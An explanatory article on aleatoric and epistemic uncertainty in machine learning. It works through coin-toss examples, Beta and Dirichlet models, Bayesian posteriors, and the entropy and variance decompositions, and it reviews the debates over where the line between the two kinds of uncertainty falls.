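# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in neural network predictions, and their treatment in subjective logic and Dirichlet models

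## Two reasons a prediction can be uncertain, and the probability needed to describe them

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome varies even when the process behind it is known (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the predictor knows too little about that process (epistemic uncertainty). Both kinds affect neural networks. A typical classification network outputs one probability per class, and it is not possible to tell from those probabilities which kind of uncertainty lies behind them.

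Coin tossing shows the difficulty. A veteran has tossed a fair coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. A newcomer has picked up a different coin, possibly a trick coin, and has not tossed it yet. Both give 50% as the probability of heads on the next toss, the veteran because half of the past tosses were heads and the newcomer because there is no evidence favouring either side.

If each person tosses once and sees heads, the veteran's probability for another head should hardly move from 50%, while the newcomer's should jump to 67% if every bias of the coin seemed equally plausible beforehand. Before that toss, the veteran should put the chance of ten heads in a row at about one in a thousand. The newcomer should put it at one in eleven, since the unknown coin may lean heavily towards heads. Describing these differences requires a curve that gives the plausibility of each possible bias between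 0 and 1, because the figure of 50% is the same for both people. The veteran's curve is a narrow spike at one half and the newcomer's is a flat line. Both curves average to one half, which is why the two people agree about a single toss.

### Definitions, and why they matter for action

The introductory survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variability of an outcome that comes from inherently random effects, and epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge about the best model. For prediction, a slightly more precise definition of aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain if the predictor knew the outcome's true probabilities given the available inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is then the uncertainty that comes from not knowing those probabilities.

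The survey compares the coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may well give each answer a probability of one half, just as for the coin. But the uncertainty about the word is entirely epistemic, because the true probability is 0 or 1 and a dictionary settles which (it means head).

Most real predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene and mapped both kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, where the image itself is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on visually difficult pixels, including those of a footpath the network failed to identify. Epistemic uncertainty usually comes from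 a lack of data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a classifier trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would help. Taking more measurements with the same ruler does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because each reading is still just as noisy.

Textbooks often shorten this distinction to "irreducible" and "reducible" uncertainty. But *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) notes that what counts as irreducible usually depends on the chosen model, and that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

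For a single forced decision, the distinction may not matter. A bet on the next toss is worth the same to the veteran and the newcomer, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often use this argument to defend working with one probability. The argument fails once the predictor can do something other than bet. If both people can study their coins for as long as they like and then bet on whichever side they prefer, practice tosses are worth a lot to the newcomer and almost nothing to the veteran. The newcomer's chance of winning, averaged over all the biases the coin might have, rises from 50% to 75%, while the veteran's rises to about 50.4%.

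The same reasoning applies to referring a decision to another person. *Reliable Classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues, 2014) describes a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis because they don't know enough about the disease, and so consults the literature or a colleague before deciding. Asking a colleague makes sense when the uncertainty is epistemic and the colleague knows something the doctor doesn't. If the illness takes one of two courses at random, and nobody can predict which, the colleague can't help, and the doctor has to accept the risk or choose a treatment that works tolerably well either way.

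### First-order and second-order distributions

A probability distribution over outcomes is a first-order distribution. Most classifiers produce one with a function called softmax. The network computes a score z_k for each of K classes, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities are always positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label on each training example. The output gives the probability of each class, but no separate measure of how much the network has learned about similar inputs.

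Entropy condenses a first-order distribution into a single measure of unpredictability:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The veteran's and newcomer's predictions both have an entropy of 1 bit, so entropy at this level doesn't distinguish them, just as the probability didn't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore consider it closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to ignorance.

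The gap causes the most trouble with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on. In *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of a doctoral thesis, Gal (2016) imagines a website that identifies dog breeds from photographs, and a visitor who uploads a picture of a cat. Softmax has to divide 100% of the probability among the breeds, and it can give nearly all of it to one. Gal proposes that the system return its guess with a warning that the picture is unlike its training data. It could then pass the case to a person or to a slower, more elaborate model. High confidence can also mislead on more ordinary pictures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test images for which EfficientNet, an image classifier, gave wrong answers probabilities of 83% and 88%.

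A second-order distribution is a distribution over first-order distributions. For a coin, the probability of heads, θ, determines the first-order distribution, so a second-order distribution is a curve over the possible values of θ, like the veteran's spike or the newcomer's flat line. For K classes, the curve becomes a surface over all vectors (θ_1, …, θ_K) whose entries add up to one.

Bayesian statistics supplies a rule for changing such a distribution as data arrive. One begins with a prior, p(θ), which describes what is plausible before seeing the data D. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that each θ gives to the data, and the result, rescaled so that it integrates to one, is the posterior:

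p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

In a Bayesian neural network, the unknown quantities are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each plausible setting of the weights gives its own softmax output for a given input, so a posterior over the weights implies a second-order distribution over the class probabilities at that input. Kendall and Gal point out that nobody can compute the posterior over the weights exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

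To predict a single outcome, one averages the first-order distributions, weighting each by its posterior plausibility. The result is an ordinary set of class probabilities in which the epistemic uncertainty has been, in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's phrase, "averaged out". They, and Senge and colleagues before them, illustrate this with the two coins above, one certainly fair and one about which nothing is known.

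A second-order distribution can also represent both sides of an old puzzle about probability. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, a page from a University of Cambridge programme on risk, retells an example from the mathematician Laplace. You know that a coin is biased but not which way. One school says that the probability of heads is one half, because you have no reason to favour either side. The other says that the probability is unknown but certainly not one half. A symmetrical curve that puts no plausibility at θ = 1/2 fits both statements, because its average is still 1/2.

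### The Beta and Dirichlet distributions

The standard second-order distribution for two outcomes is the Beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, α_1 for heads and α_2 for tails, and its density is

p(θ) = θ^(α_1 − 1) (1 − θ)^(α_2 − 1) / B(α_1, α_2)

where B(α_1, α_2) is the constant that makes the total area one. Write S for the sum α_1 + α_2. The mean is m = α_1/S, and the variance is m(1 − m)/(S + 1).

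Statisticians like this family because updating it only requires counting. A coin with bias θ lands heads with probability θ, so after one head Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ. This raises the exponent of θ by one, which is the same as adding one to α_1. A tail multiplies the density by 1 − θ and adds one to α_2. The result is again a Beta distribution, and the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

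When α_1 = α_2 = 1, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so Beta(1,1) describes the newcomer's beliefs. If the veteran also started with Beta(1,1) and then saw 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, the veteran's distribution is now Beta(5001,5001).

| | Newcomer, Beta(1,1) | Veteran, Beta(5001,5001) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of parameters, S | 2 | 10,002 |
| Mean probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
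| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance of θ | 0.083 | 0.000025 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| Central 95% range for θ | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
| Mean after one more head | 0.667 | 0.50005 |

The Dirichlet distribution extends this to K classes, with one positive parameter α_k for each:

p(θ_1, …, θ_K) = [Γ(S) / Π_k Γ(α_k)] · Π_k θ_k^(α_k − 1)

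S is again the sum of the parameters, called the Dirichlet strength, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The mean probability of class k is m_k = α_k/S, and its variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1). Each observation of class k adds one to α_k and leaves the other parameters unchanged.

With three classes, Dirichlet(1,1,1) treats every set of class probabilities as equally plausible. Eight observations of class one and two of class two change it to Dirichlet(9,3,1), with means of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. Dirichlet(90,30,10) has the same means, but the standard deviation for class one falls from 0.12 to 0.04. The ratios between the parameters determine the prediction, and their sum, S, determines how tightly the distribution is concentrated around it. Subjective logic, a formalism for reasoning under partial ignorance, calculates vacuity, its measure of missing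 evidence, from S.

Once the means are given, however, S is the only number left to set, so a Dirichlet cannot describe someone who knows that class three has a probability of exactly one third but has no idea how the rest divides between classes one and two. Spread is also an imperfect measure of ignorance. Beta(0.1,0.1) has a variance of 0.21, well above that of the flat Beta(1,1), yet it expresses a fairly definite opinion that the coin lands nearly always heads or nearly always tails. Hüllermeier and Waegeman object to variance in general for the same reason, that the uniform distribution does not maximise it.

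The counts for a coin come from tossing it. An image classifier rarely receives the same photograph twice, so a network that outputs Dirichlet parameters has no counts for a new input and must infer them from similar examples.

### Where the terms come from

The double meaning of probability is about as old as its mathematics. Ian Hacking, in *Duality*, a chapter of *The Emergence of Probability*, dates the birth of the subject to the decade around 1660, when Huygens published the first textbook, John Graunt drew inferences from mortality records, and Pascal extended the reasoning from games of chance to belief in God. Hacking called probability "Janus-faced" because it describes both randomness and degrees of belief. Gal traces "aleatoric" to the Latin for a dice player and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge. Engineers who assess rare disasters put the distinction to practical use. Seismologists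 have used it widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. Helton (1994), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Performance Assessments for Complex Systems*, drew the same distinction under the names "stochastic" and "subjective". Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues insisted on treating the two separately in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), guidance written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The National Academies reviewed that guidance in *Treatment of Uncertainty* and judged that much, if not most, of the work in an analysis done this way would go into the epistemic part.

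Machine learning took the terms from engineering. Senge and colleagues were among the early users, with a classifier that returned four numbers for each case: the degree of support for each of two classes, and the degrees of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They tried it on records of patients with chest pain. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues credit the terms' popularity mainly to Gal's thesis and two 2017 papers, one of them by Kendall and Gal. They also argue that these works use each term for several different mathematical quantities.

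## Where the line between noise and ignorance falls

Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the outcome's true probabilities given the available inputs, so the same uncertainty can be noise for one predictor and ignorance for another with different inputs.

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will react badly to a drug, and records only their age. Half of the patients react, whatever their age, so the true probability given age is 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and a million more records would not change that. But suppose the reaction depends entirely on one gene, which half of the patients carry. Once the clinic tests for the gene, the true probability for each patient is 0 or 1, and no aleatoric uncertainty is left. At first the clinic still can't predict who will react, because it doesn't know whether carriers or non-carriers do. The uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is now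 epistemic. If the clinic knows that the gene determines the reaction, it can remove this uncertainty by observing whether one tested patient reacts.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. They add that extra features generally lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. For example, a clinic that ran ten yes-or-no tests instead of one would sort its patients into 1,024 possible groups, and a hundred records would leave at least 924 of them empty.

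The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. On their view, the modeller chooses the label and so shows others which uncertainties he or she intends to work on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote them with approval but leave less to the modeller. They draw the distinction only within a fixed setting, which consists of the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the class of models and the process that generates the data. Changing the setting can make aleatoric uncertainty epistemic, or the reverse.

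The two positions differ when a disease is so rare that the clinic expects never to see another case. Read literally, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion makes all the uncertainty about the disease's course aleatory, because the modeller sees no way to reduce it. For Hüllermeier and Waegeman, the part that comes from having seen too few patients is still epistemic. Their view seems more useful here, because a doctor at another hospital may have seen more cases.

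Neither position makes the line arbitrary. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the split as a modelling convention that depends on the features and the model class, not a property of the data. But once the features are stated, the probability of a reaction given those features is a fact about the patients.

### When the model is too simple

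The choice of model class can make outcomes look random even when the inputs fully determine them. Suppose seeds always germinate at temperatures in the middle third of a range and never outside it. A researcher tests temperatures spread evenly over the range and fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose predicted probability can only rise with temperature or only fall. By symmetry, the best such model predicts one third at every temperature. The entropy of that prediction is 0.92 bits, although the true entropy is zero, and testing more seeds will not reduce it. If the researcher adds the square of the same temperature readings as an input, the predicted probability can rise and then fall, and the model can fit the pattern as closely as desired.

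Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish three predictors in such a case: the best possible predictor, which here gives 0 or 1; the best predictor in the chosen class, which gives one third; and the predictor that training produces, which after twenty seeds might give 40%. They call doubt about the gap between the first two "model uncertainty" and doubt about the gap between the last two "approximation uncertainty", and they class both as epistemic. For deep networks, which can represent very many functions, they think it safe to treat model uncertainty as close to zero, though approximation uncertainty tends to be high when data are sparse.

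Small networks can show the same false noise as the logistic regression. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained networks of different widths on a two-class problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. With 20,000 examples, networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. This excess uncertainty disappeared in wider networks, but anyone who had only tried adding data would have mistaken it for noise. With 200 examples, wider networks also became more confident, but an intermediate width matched the true probabilities most closely. The widest networks almost memorised their examples and became overconfident.

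Researchers disagree about whether this misfit is aleatoric or epistemic. Some define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that the best model in the class still has after unlimited data, which makes the germination model's 0.92 bits aleatoric. Others, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, count switching to a better model class as a way to reduce uncertainty, which makes the 0.92 bits epistemic. Defining aleatoric uncertainty by the true probabilities also makes them epistemic, since the seeds' true probabilities are 0 or 1 whatever model the researcher fits. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that when a method ignores this kind of bias, its aleatoric estimates are too high and its epistemic estimates too low.

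### What a posterior over the weights misses

Gillis and Trappenberg describe a Bayesian view in which the posterior over a network's weights captures epistemic uncertainty. But "epistemic" can cover at least four sources of error, and even an exact posterior reflects only some of them.

| Source | What would reduce it | Does an exact posterior over the weights reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | More examples of the same kind | Yes |
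| A model class that cannot fit the process | A richer class | No |
| Training that ended at poor weights | Better or longer training | No |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Data from the new region | Only if the class includes models that fit the old data and differ on the new inputs |

The germination model shows why the posterior doesn't reveal that a model class is wrong. As seeds accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the weights that predict one third everywhere. Its spread shrinks towards zero, although the prediction remains wrong at every temperature. Representing uncertainty about the model class would require beliefs about which class is right, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman don't consider such an analysis feasible in practice.

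Failed optimisation is outside the posterior for a different reason. The prior, the model and the data fully determine an exact posterior, so it contains no information about how well a particular training run went. Practical methods involve training, and its accidents can affect their estimates. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. Under some training conditions, the disagreement falls to zero while ignorance remains. Under others, it reflects the networks' random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting.

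Uncertainty about shifted inputs is harder to classify as aleatoric or epistemic, as a small example from Young shows. The input can be 0 or 1, but every training example has input 0, with a label decided by a fair coin toss. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, decides the label at input 1. The uncertainty about that label is 1 bit, all of it epistemic, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. Yet the training data contain no information about the hidden bit, so more examples from the same source would not reduce the uncertainty, though one labelled example at input 1 would remove it.

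A posterior over the hidden bit correctly stays at fifty-fifty however much training data arrives. But a model class that forced both inputs to share one probability would produce a narrow spike at 50%, like the veteran's curve for the coin. A posterior can also fail when the process itself changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the examples of a coin that someone swaps for another between tosses and a game that gains a new outcome, "invalid". The veteran's 10,000 tosses don't help predict the replacement coin. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, by Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, proposes treating uncertainty about the domain as a third source, separate from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

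Young's example also undermines the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Researchers often measure epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the example, the mutual information is 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic, even though more data from the same source would remove none of it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples from the same source can remove and a part that requires a different source. The boundary is gradual in practice. If one training example in a million had input 1, a model could in principle learn the label for that input, but a dataset much smaller than a million examples would probably be useless for learning it.

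New data can even create epistemic uncertainty by this measure. Young describes a sensor that reports only whether two independent fair bits match. Before the reading, knowing one bit doesn't help predict the other, so their mutual information is zero. After the reading, knowing one bit determines the other, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Total uncertainty about the bit to be predicted is 1 bit throughout, so the reading has turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, as in the gene test example.

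### Spread of beliefs or excess risk

Behind several of these disputes are two different ideas of what epistemic uncertainty measures. One is the spread of the models that the predictor still finds plausible. The other is excess risk, the amount by which the deployed predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the true and predicted probabilities of class k are p_k and q_k, then

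excess risk = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

This is zero when the prediction matches the truth, and positive otherwise.

Defining epistemic uncertainty as excess risk gives an odd result when a guess happens to be right. The newcomer with an untested coin predicts 50% heads. If the coin is fair, the excess risk is zero, so by this definition the newcomer has no epistemic uncertainty. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the excess risk is 0.53 bits, although the newcomer knows nothing about the coin in either case.

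If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of the posterior over a model's weights, the germination model has none after unlimited data. But its excess risk is still 0.92 bits per seed, because a better model could predict every seed correctly.

The average excess risk over all possible biases, weighted by how plausible the newcomer considers each one, equals the mutual information for the newcomer's flat curve, about 0.28 bits. Mutual information is therefore the predictor's estimate of its own excess risk. The estimate can be useful if the predictor's beliefs are reasonable, but it is worthless if they exclude the truth, as they do for the germination model. The decision whether to collect more data has to rely on this estimate, because computing the actual excess risk requires the true probabilities.

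### Maximal or minimal?

People who agree to measure the spread of plausible models can still disagree about which spread is large. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., ICLR Blogposts, 2025) collects nine schools of thought about the two terms, several of which contradict each other. It gives the example of a learner that has narrowed the probability of the positive class to two possibilities, exactly 0 or exactly 1. This is like knowing that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which.

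Suppose the two possibilities are equally plausible. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, as measured by mutual information, the learner's is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, because one model gives heads a probability of 1 and the other gives tails a probability of 1. The newcomer's flat curve gives only 0.28 bits. But Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms under which epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of plausible models shrinks. By that standard the learner has almost none, having ruled out every coin but two, and the newcomer has the maximum. A third approach measures how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of the input, so the result depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen.

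Kirchhof and colleagues regard these answers as equally well grounded. The answers seem to address different questions. For the two-sided puzzle, a single toss turns a useless forecast into a certain one, so the value of information about the next toss is as high as it can be. The newcomer would need hundreds of tosses to learn the bias to within a few percentage points, but might gain little from them if the coin turned out to be nearly fair. Disagreement is a better guide than the size of the plausible set to how much the next prediction could improve, but a worse guide to how much remains unknown about the coin.

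The same article gives an example in which it is hard to say even which inputs are available. A chatbot that receives an ambiguous question can ask the user what they meant. The uncertainty about the right answer is aleatoric given only the conversation so far, because the text doesn't settle it, but epistemic if we count the chatbot's option to ask a follow-up question. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen make a similar argument about engineering decisions taken in sequence, where an uncertainty can count as epistemic until the agent stops gathering information. Kirchhof and colleagues want anyone who uses the two words to state exactly what they mean and what task the estimate is for, but they don't propose abandoning the words.

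### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and recommend replacing the two-way view. They start from a decision and a loss function, which measures how bad each action would be under each possible outcome. The predictor picks the action with the lowest expected loss under its current beliefs, and its uncertainty is defined as that expected loss. This is the variance of the prediction under squared error, and its entropy under the logarithmic loss above. People making different decisions may therefore need different measures of uncertainty.

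The reducible part is the amount by which this uncertainty would fall, on average, after unlimited new data:

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited data

The result depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for gathering data. In Young's example, the reducible part is zero if the policy samples only input 0, and 1 bit if it also samples input 1. The definition works for any method that turns data into predictions and doesn't require a posterior over weights.

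Bickford Smith and colleagues use this account to separate quantities that they believe researchers have confused. For aleatoric uncertainty, the relevant quantity is the entropy of the model's prediction after unlimited data. Researchers have confused it with the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data and the average entropy of the individual models' current predictions. The final prediction need not match the process that generated either dataset, and the current average is only an estimate of the final prediction's entropy. For epistemic uncertainty, researchers have confused the long-run fall in predictive entropy with mutual information and with the entropy of the weights. The weights can be very uncertain while the predictions are not, because many settings of the weights may give the same output.

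They also object to two other associations. A model's uncertainty does not measure its accuracy, since a model can be confident but wrong. There is also no guarantee that, on inputs far from the training data, aleatoric estimates stay level while epistemic estimates rise, the pattern Kendall and Gal had suggested.

Their claim that mutual information can be a poor estimator is easy to check with the newcomer's coin. After one toss that lands heads, the newcomer predicts 67% heads, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. The average entropy over the biases that are still plausible is 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.20 bits, and the newcomer should expect unlimited tosses to reduce the uncertainty by that amount. If the coin is fair, however, the prediction will return to 50% and the entropy will rise by 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The forecast of a fall is wrong for this coin, although it is correct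 on average over all the coins that the newcomer considers possible.

Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with a fair coin and with normally distributed data, using between 1 and 1,000 observations. The estimates could be far off with few observations, but improved with more. Mutual information was better at estimating how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. They suggest that this explains its success in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. In the active-learning experiments they report, mutual information led to better models than predictive entropy did, even though it tended to be the worse estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty.

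The decision-theoretic account has practical limits, which its proponents acknowledge. Because nobody has unlimited data, they advise estimating the benefit of a specific, finite batch. The model must then simulate data it has not seen, and a model that is badly wrong about the process that generates the data will simulate the wrong data.

Calling uncertainty "reducible" may also be misleading, because more data can increase it. When Alamri and colleagues trained a sufficiently flexible network on few examples, it was overconfident. More examples made it more uncertain and brought its predictions closer to the true probabilities. They therefore track the distance between the predicted and true probabilities as a separate quantity, which they call grounding. The true probabilities are usually unknown outside artificial problems, so grounding helps more with understanding uncertainty than with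 measuring it.

### The case for keeping the split

In the best reply to these criticisms, summarised by Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) accept that the split depends on the modelling setup, which determines whether one may add data, add features or use a richer model class. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. On this view, the failures that critics have found are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" and do not invalidate the distinction itself.

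This is a good answer to the complaint that the terms are incoherent. It is also close to what Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued earlier, and it handles Young's example. If any kind of data counts, the uncertainty is reducible because a single example at input 1 would reduce it, so the definition agrees with the measure again. Young grants this, but points out that common practice relies on more data from the same source being enough to reduce epistemic uncertainty. Active-learning systems select inputs with high epistemic uncertainty for more sampling, and researchers test an estimator by checking that its output shrinks as the training set grows.

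We can keep the two-way split if we state what is allowed to change, such as the inputs or the model class. The clinic that reports 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty given age alone has made a definite claim, and a colleague with a gene test can call the same bit epistemic without disputing it. If the clinic labelled its estimate "aleatoric" without naming the inputs or the model class, that colleague could not tell from the label whether the test was worth buying.

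## Splitting total uncertainty into two numbers

Once the inputs and the model class are fixed, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can each be quantified. The usual method uses several models that all fit the data, such as separately trained networks or samples from a posterior. It treats the average uncertainty within the models' predictions as aleatoric and the extra uncertainty from differences between the predictions as epistemic.

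### Variance, for numerical outcomes

Suppose two equally plausible models forecast how many days a parcel will take. One predicts a mean of 2 days with a variance of 1, and the other a mean of 4 days with a variance of 3. We can combine the forecasts by picking one of the models at random and then drawing a delivery time from it.

The variance of any quantity Y is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Under a model with mean μ and variance σ², the average of Y² is σ² + μ². Averaging over the models, which we write as E, gives

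Var(Y) = E[σ² + μ²] − (E[μ])² = E[σ²] + Var(μ)

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. The first term, E[σ²], is the average of the models' variances and measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second, Var(μ), is the variance of their means and measures epistemic uncertainty. For the parcel, the average variance is 2. The two means are 2 and 4 days, which average 3 and have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. We can check this by calculating the total directly. The expected squared delivery times under the two models are 5 and 19, which average 12, and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives 12 − 3² = 3.

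If the predictor learned which model was right, the variance would become 1 or 3, with an average of 2. The epistemic part is the expected drop in variance from 3 to 2.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived this split, and a similar one for entropy, for a type of Bayesian neural network. They suggest taking square roots when squared units are awkward, but the parts then no longer add up to the total. For the parcel, the standard deviations are 1.41 days and 1 day, and the total is 1.73 days.

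### Entropy, for classes

Labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no mean, so classifiers usually rely on entropy instead. Let q be the class probabilities from one model and q̄ the average over all the models. A standard measure of how far q lies from q̄ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same formula that gave excess risk under logarithmic loss:

KL(q ‖ q̄) = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / q̄_k)

Averaging this over the models and splitting the logarithm gives

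E[KL(q ‖ q̄)] = −Σ_k q̄_k log q̄_k + E[Σ_k q_k log q_k] = H(q̄) − E[H(q)]

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. Rearranging gives the split:

H(q̄) = E[H(q)] + mutual information

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual models' predictions is the aleatoric part. The difference between them is the mutual information, which is the epistemic part. Mutual information is never negative, so the averaged prediction never has lower entropy than the individual predictions have on average.

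Two pairs of models can have the same total uncertainty but split it differently. In the first pair, both models give the positive class a probability of 0.5. In the second, one gives it 0.99 and the other 0.01. Both pairs average to 0.5, so each pair's total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. (Nats are the units of entropy with natural logarithms, and 0.693 nats is 1 bit.) In the first pair, each model's entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the mutual information is 0. In the second, each model's entropy is 0.056 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.637 nats.

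Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much a new label should reveal about which model is right. Depeweg and colleagues used it to decide which data to collect. On a problem with three clusters of training points and uneven noise, mutual information was highest in the gaps between the clusters, while total entropy did not pick out these gaps. Over 150 rounds of adding data, choosing points by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy on this problem and on a simulated control problem. The two methods did about equally well on a third problem.

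Entropy is less convenient for numerical outcomes. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −0.88 nats, and converting the measurements to centimetres raises it to 3.72. Alamri and colleagues point out that entropy can't be a variance because it can be negative. For classification, the entropy split is still standard practice, according to *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning.

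### What a measure should do

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy split but doubt that its terms are good measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They propose six properties that measures of uncertainty should have, and the entropy measures have only some of them.

| Property | Do the entropy measures have it? |
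|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the predictor is sure of the class probabilities | Yes |
| Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest for a flat second-order distribution | Total only |
| Spreading beliefs out around the same average raises total and epistemic uncertainty | Epistemic only |
| Shifting beliefs towards equal class probabilities, with the same spread, raises total and aleatoric uncertainty | Total only |
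| Shifting beliefs in any direction, with the same spread, leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | No |

The flat distribution doesn't maximise mutual information. The newcomer's flat distribution gives 0.28 bits, well below the 1 bit for a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. Mutual information depends on how far the plausible models are from their average, and most of the newcomer's are fairly close to it. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

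Total entropy doesn't respond to spread because it depends only on the averaged prediction, as the two pairs of models above show.

Expected entropy can fall when a shift in beliefs should raise it. Suppose a predictor gives a 25% chance that the probability of the positive class is 0.98, and a 75% chance that it is 0.30. Raising 0.98 and 0.30 by 0.01 each moves the average from 0.47 to 0.48, closer to one half. But the expected entropy falls from 0.696 to 0.690 bits, because entropy drops steeply as a probability approaches 1.

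Mutual information is sensitive to location for a similar reason. Models that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats. For models that predict 0 and 0.2, which are just as far apart, it is 0.075. The effect can be much smaller. When Alamri and colleagues moved a flat distribution from the range 0.3–0.7 to the range 0.45–0.85, mutual information rose only from 0.027 to 0.030 nats. For two classes and a narrow spread of beliefs around a mean m,

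mutual information ≈ variance / (2m(1 − m))

The same variance therefore counts for more when m is close to 0 or 1. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses this approximation to build a measure with a separate contribution from each class, and treats the dependence on m as a correction for the boundary. That seems reasonable for rare events, because whether a vaccine harms 0% or 20% of patients matters more than whether a coin lands heads 40% or 60% of the time.

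Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information can fall when beliefs spread out, but their example doesn't show this. It compares an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 with the flat distribution, which changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Several of the same researchers later proved that mutual information doesn't fall when beliefs spread out around the same average.

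Their objection to expected entropy as a measure of noise is more serious. Suppose the newcomer's coin has two heads, so its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The newcomer's expected entropy is 0.72 bits before the first toss and 0.36 bits after ten heads, although the coin has not changed. The aleatoric estimate averages over the predictor's beliefs, so it can be too high or too low while those beliefs are vague.

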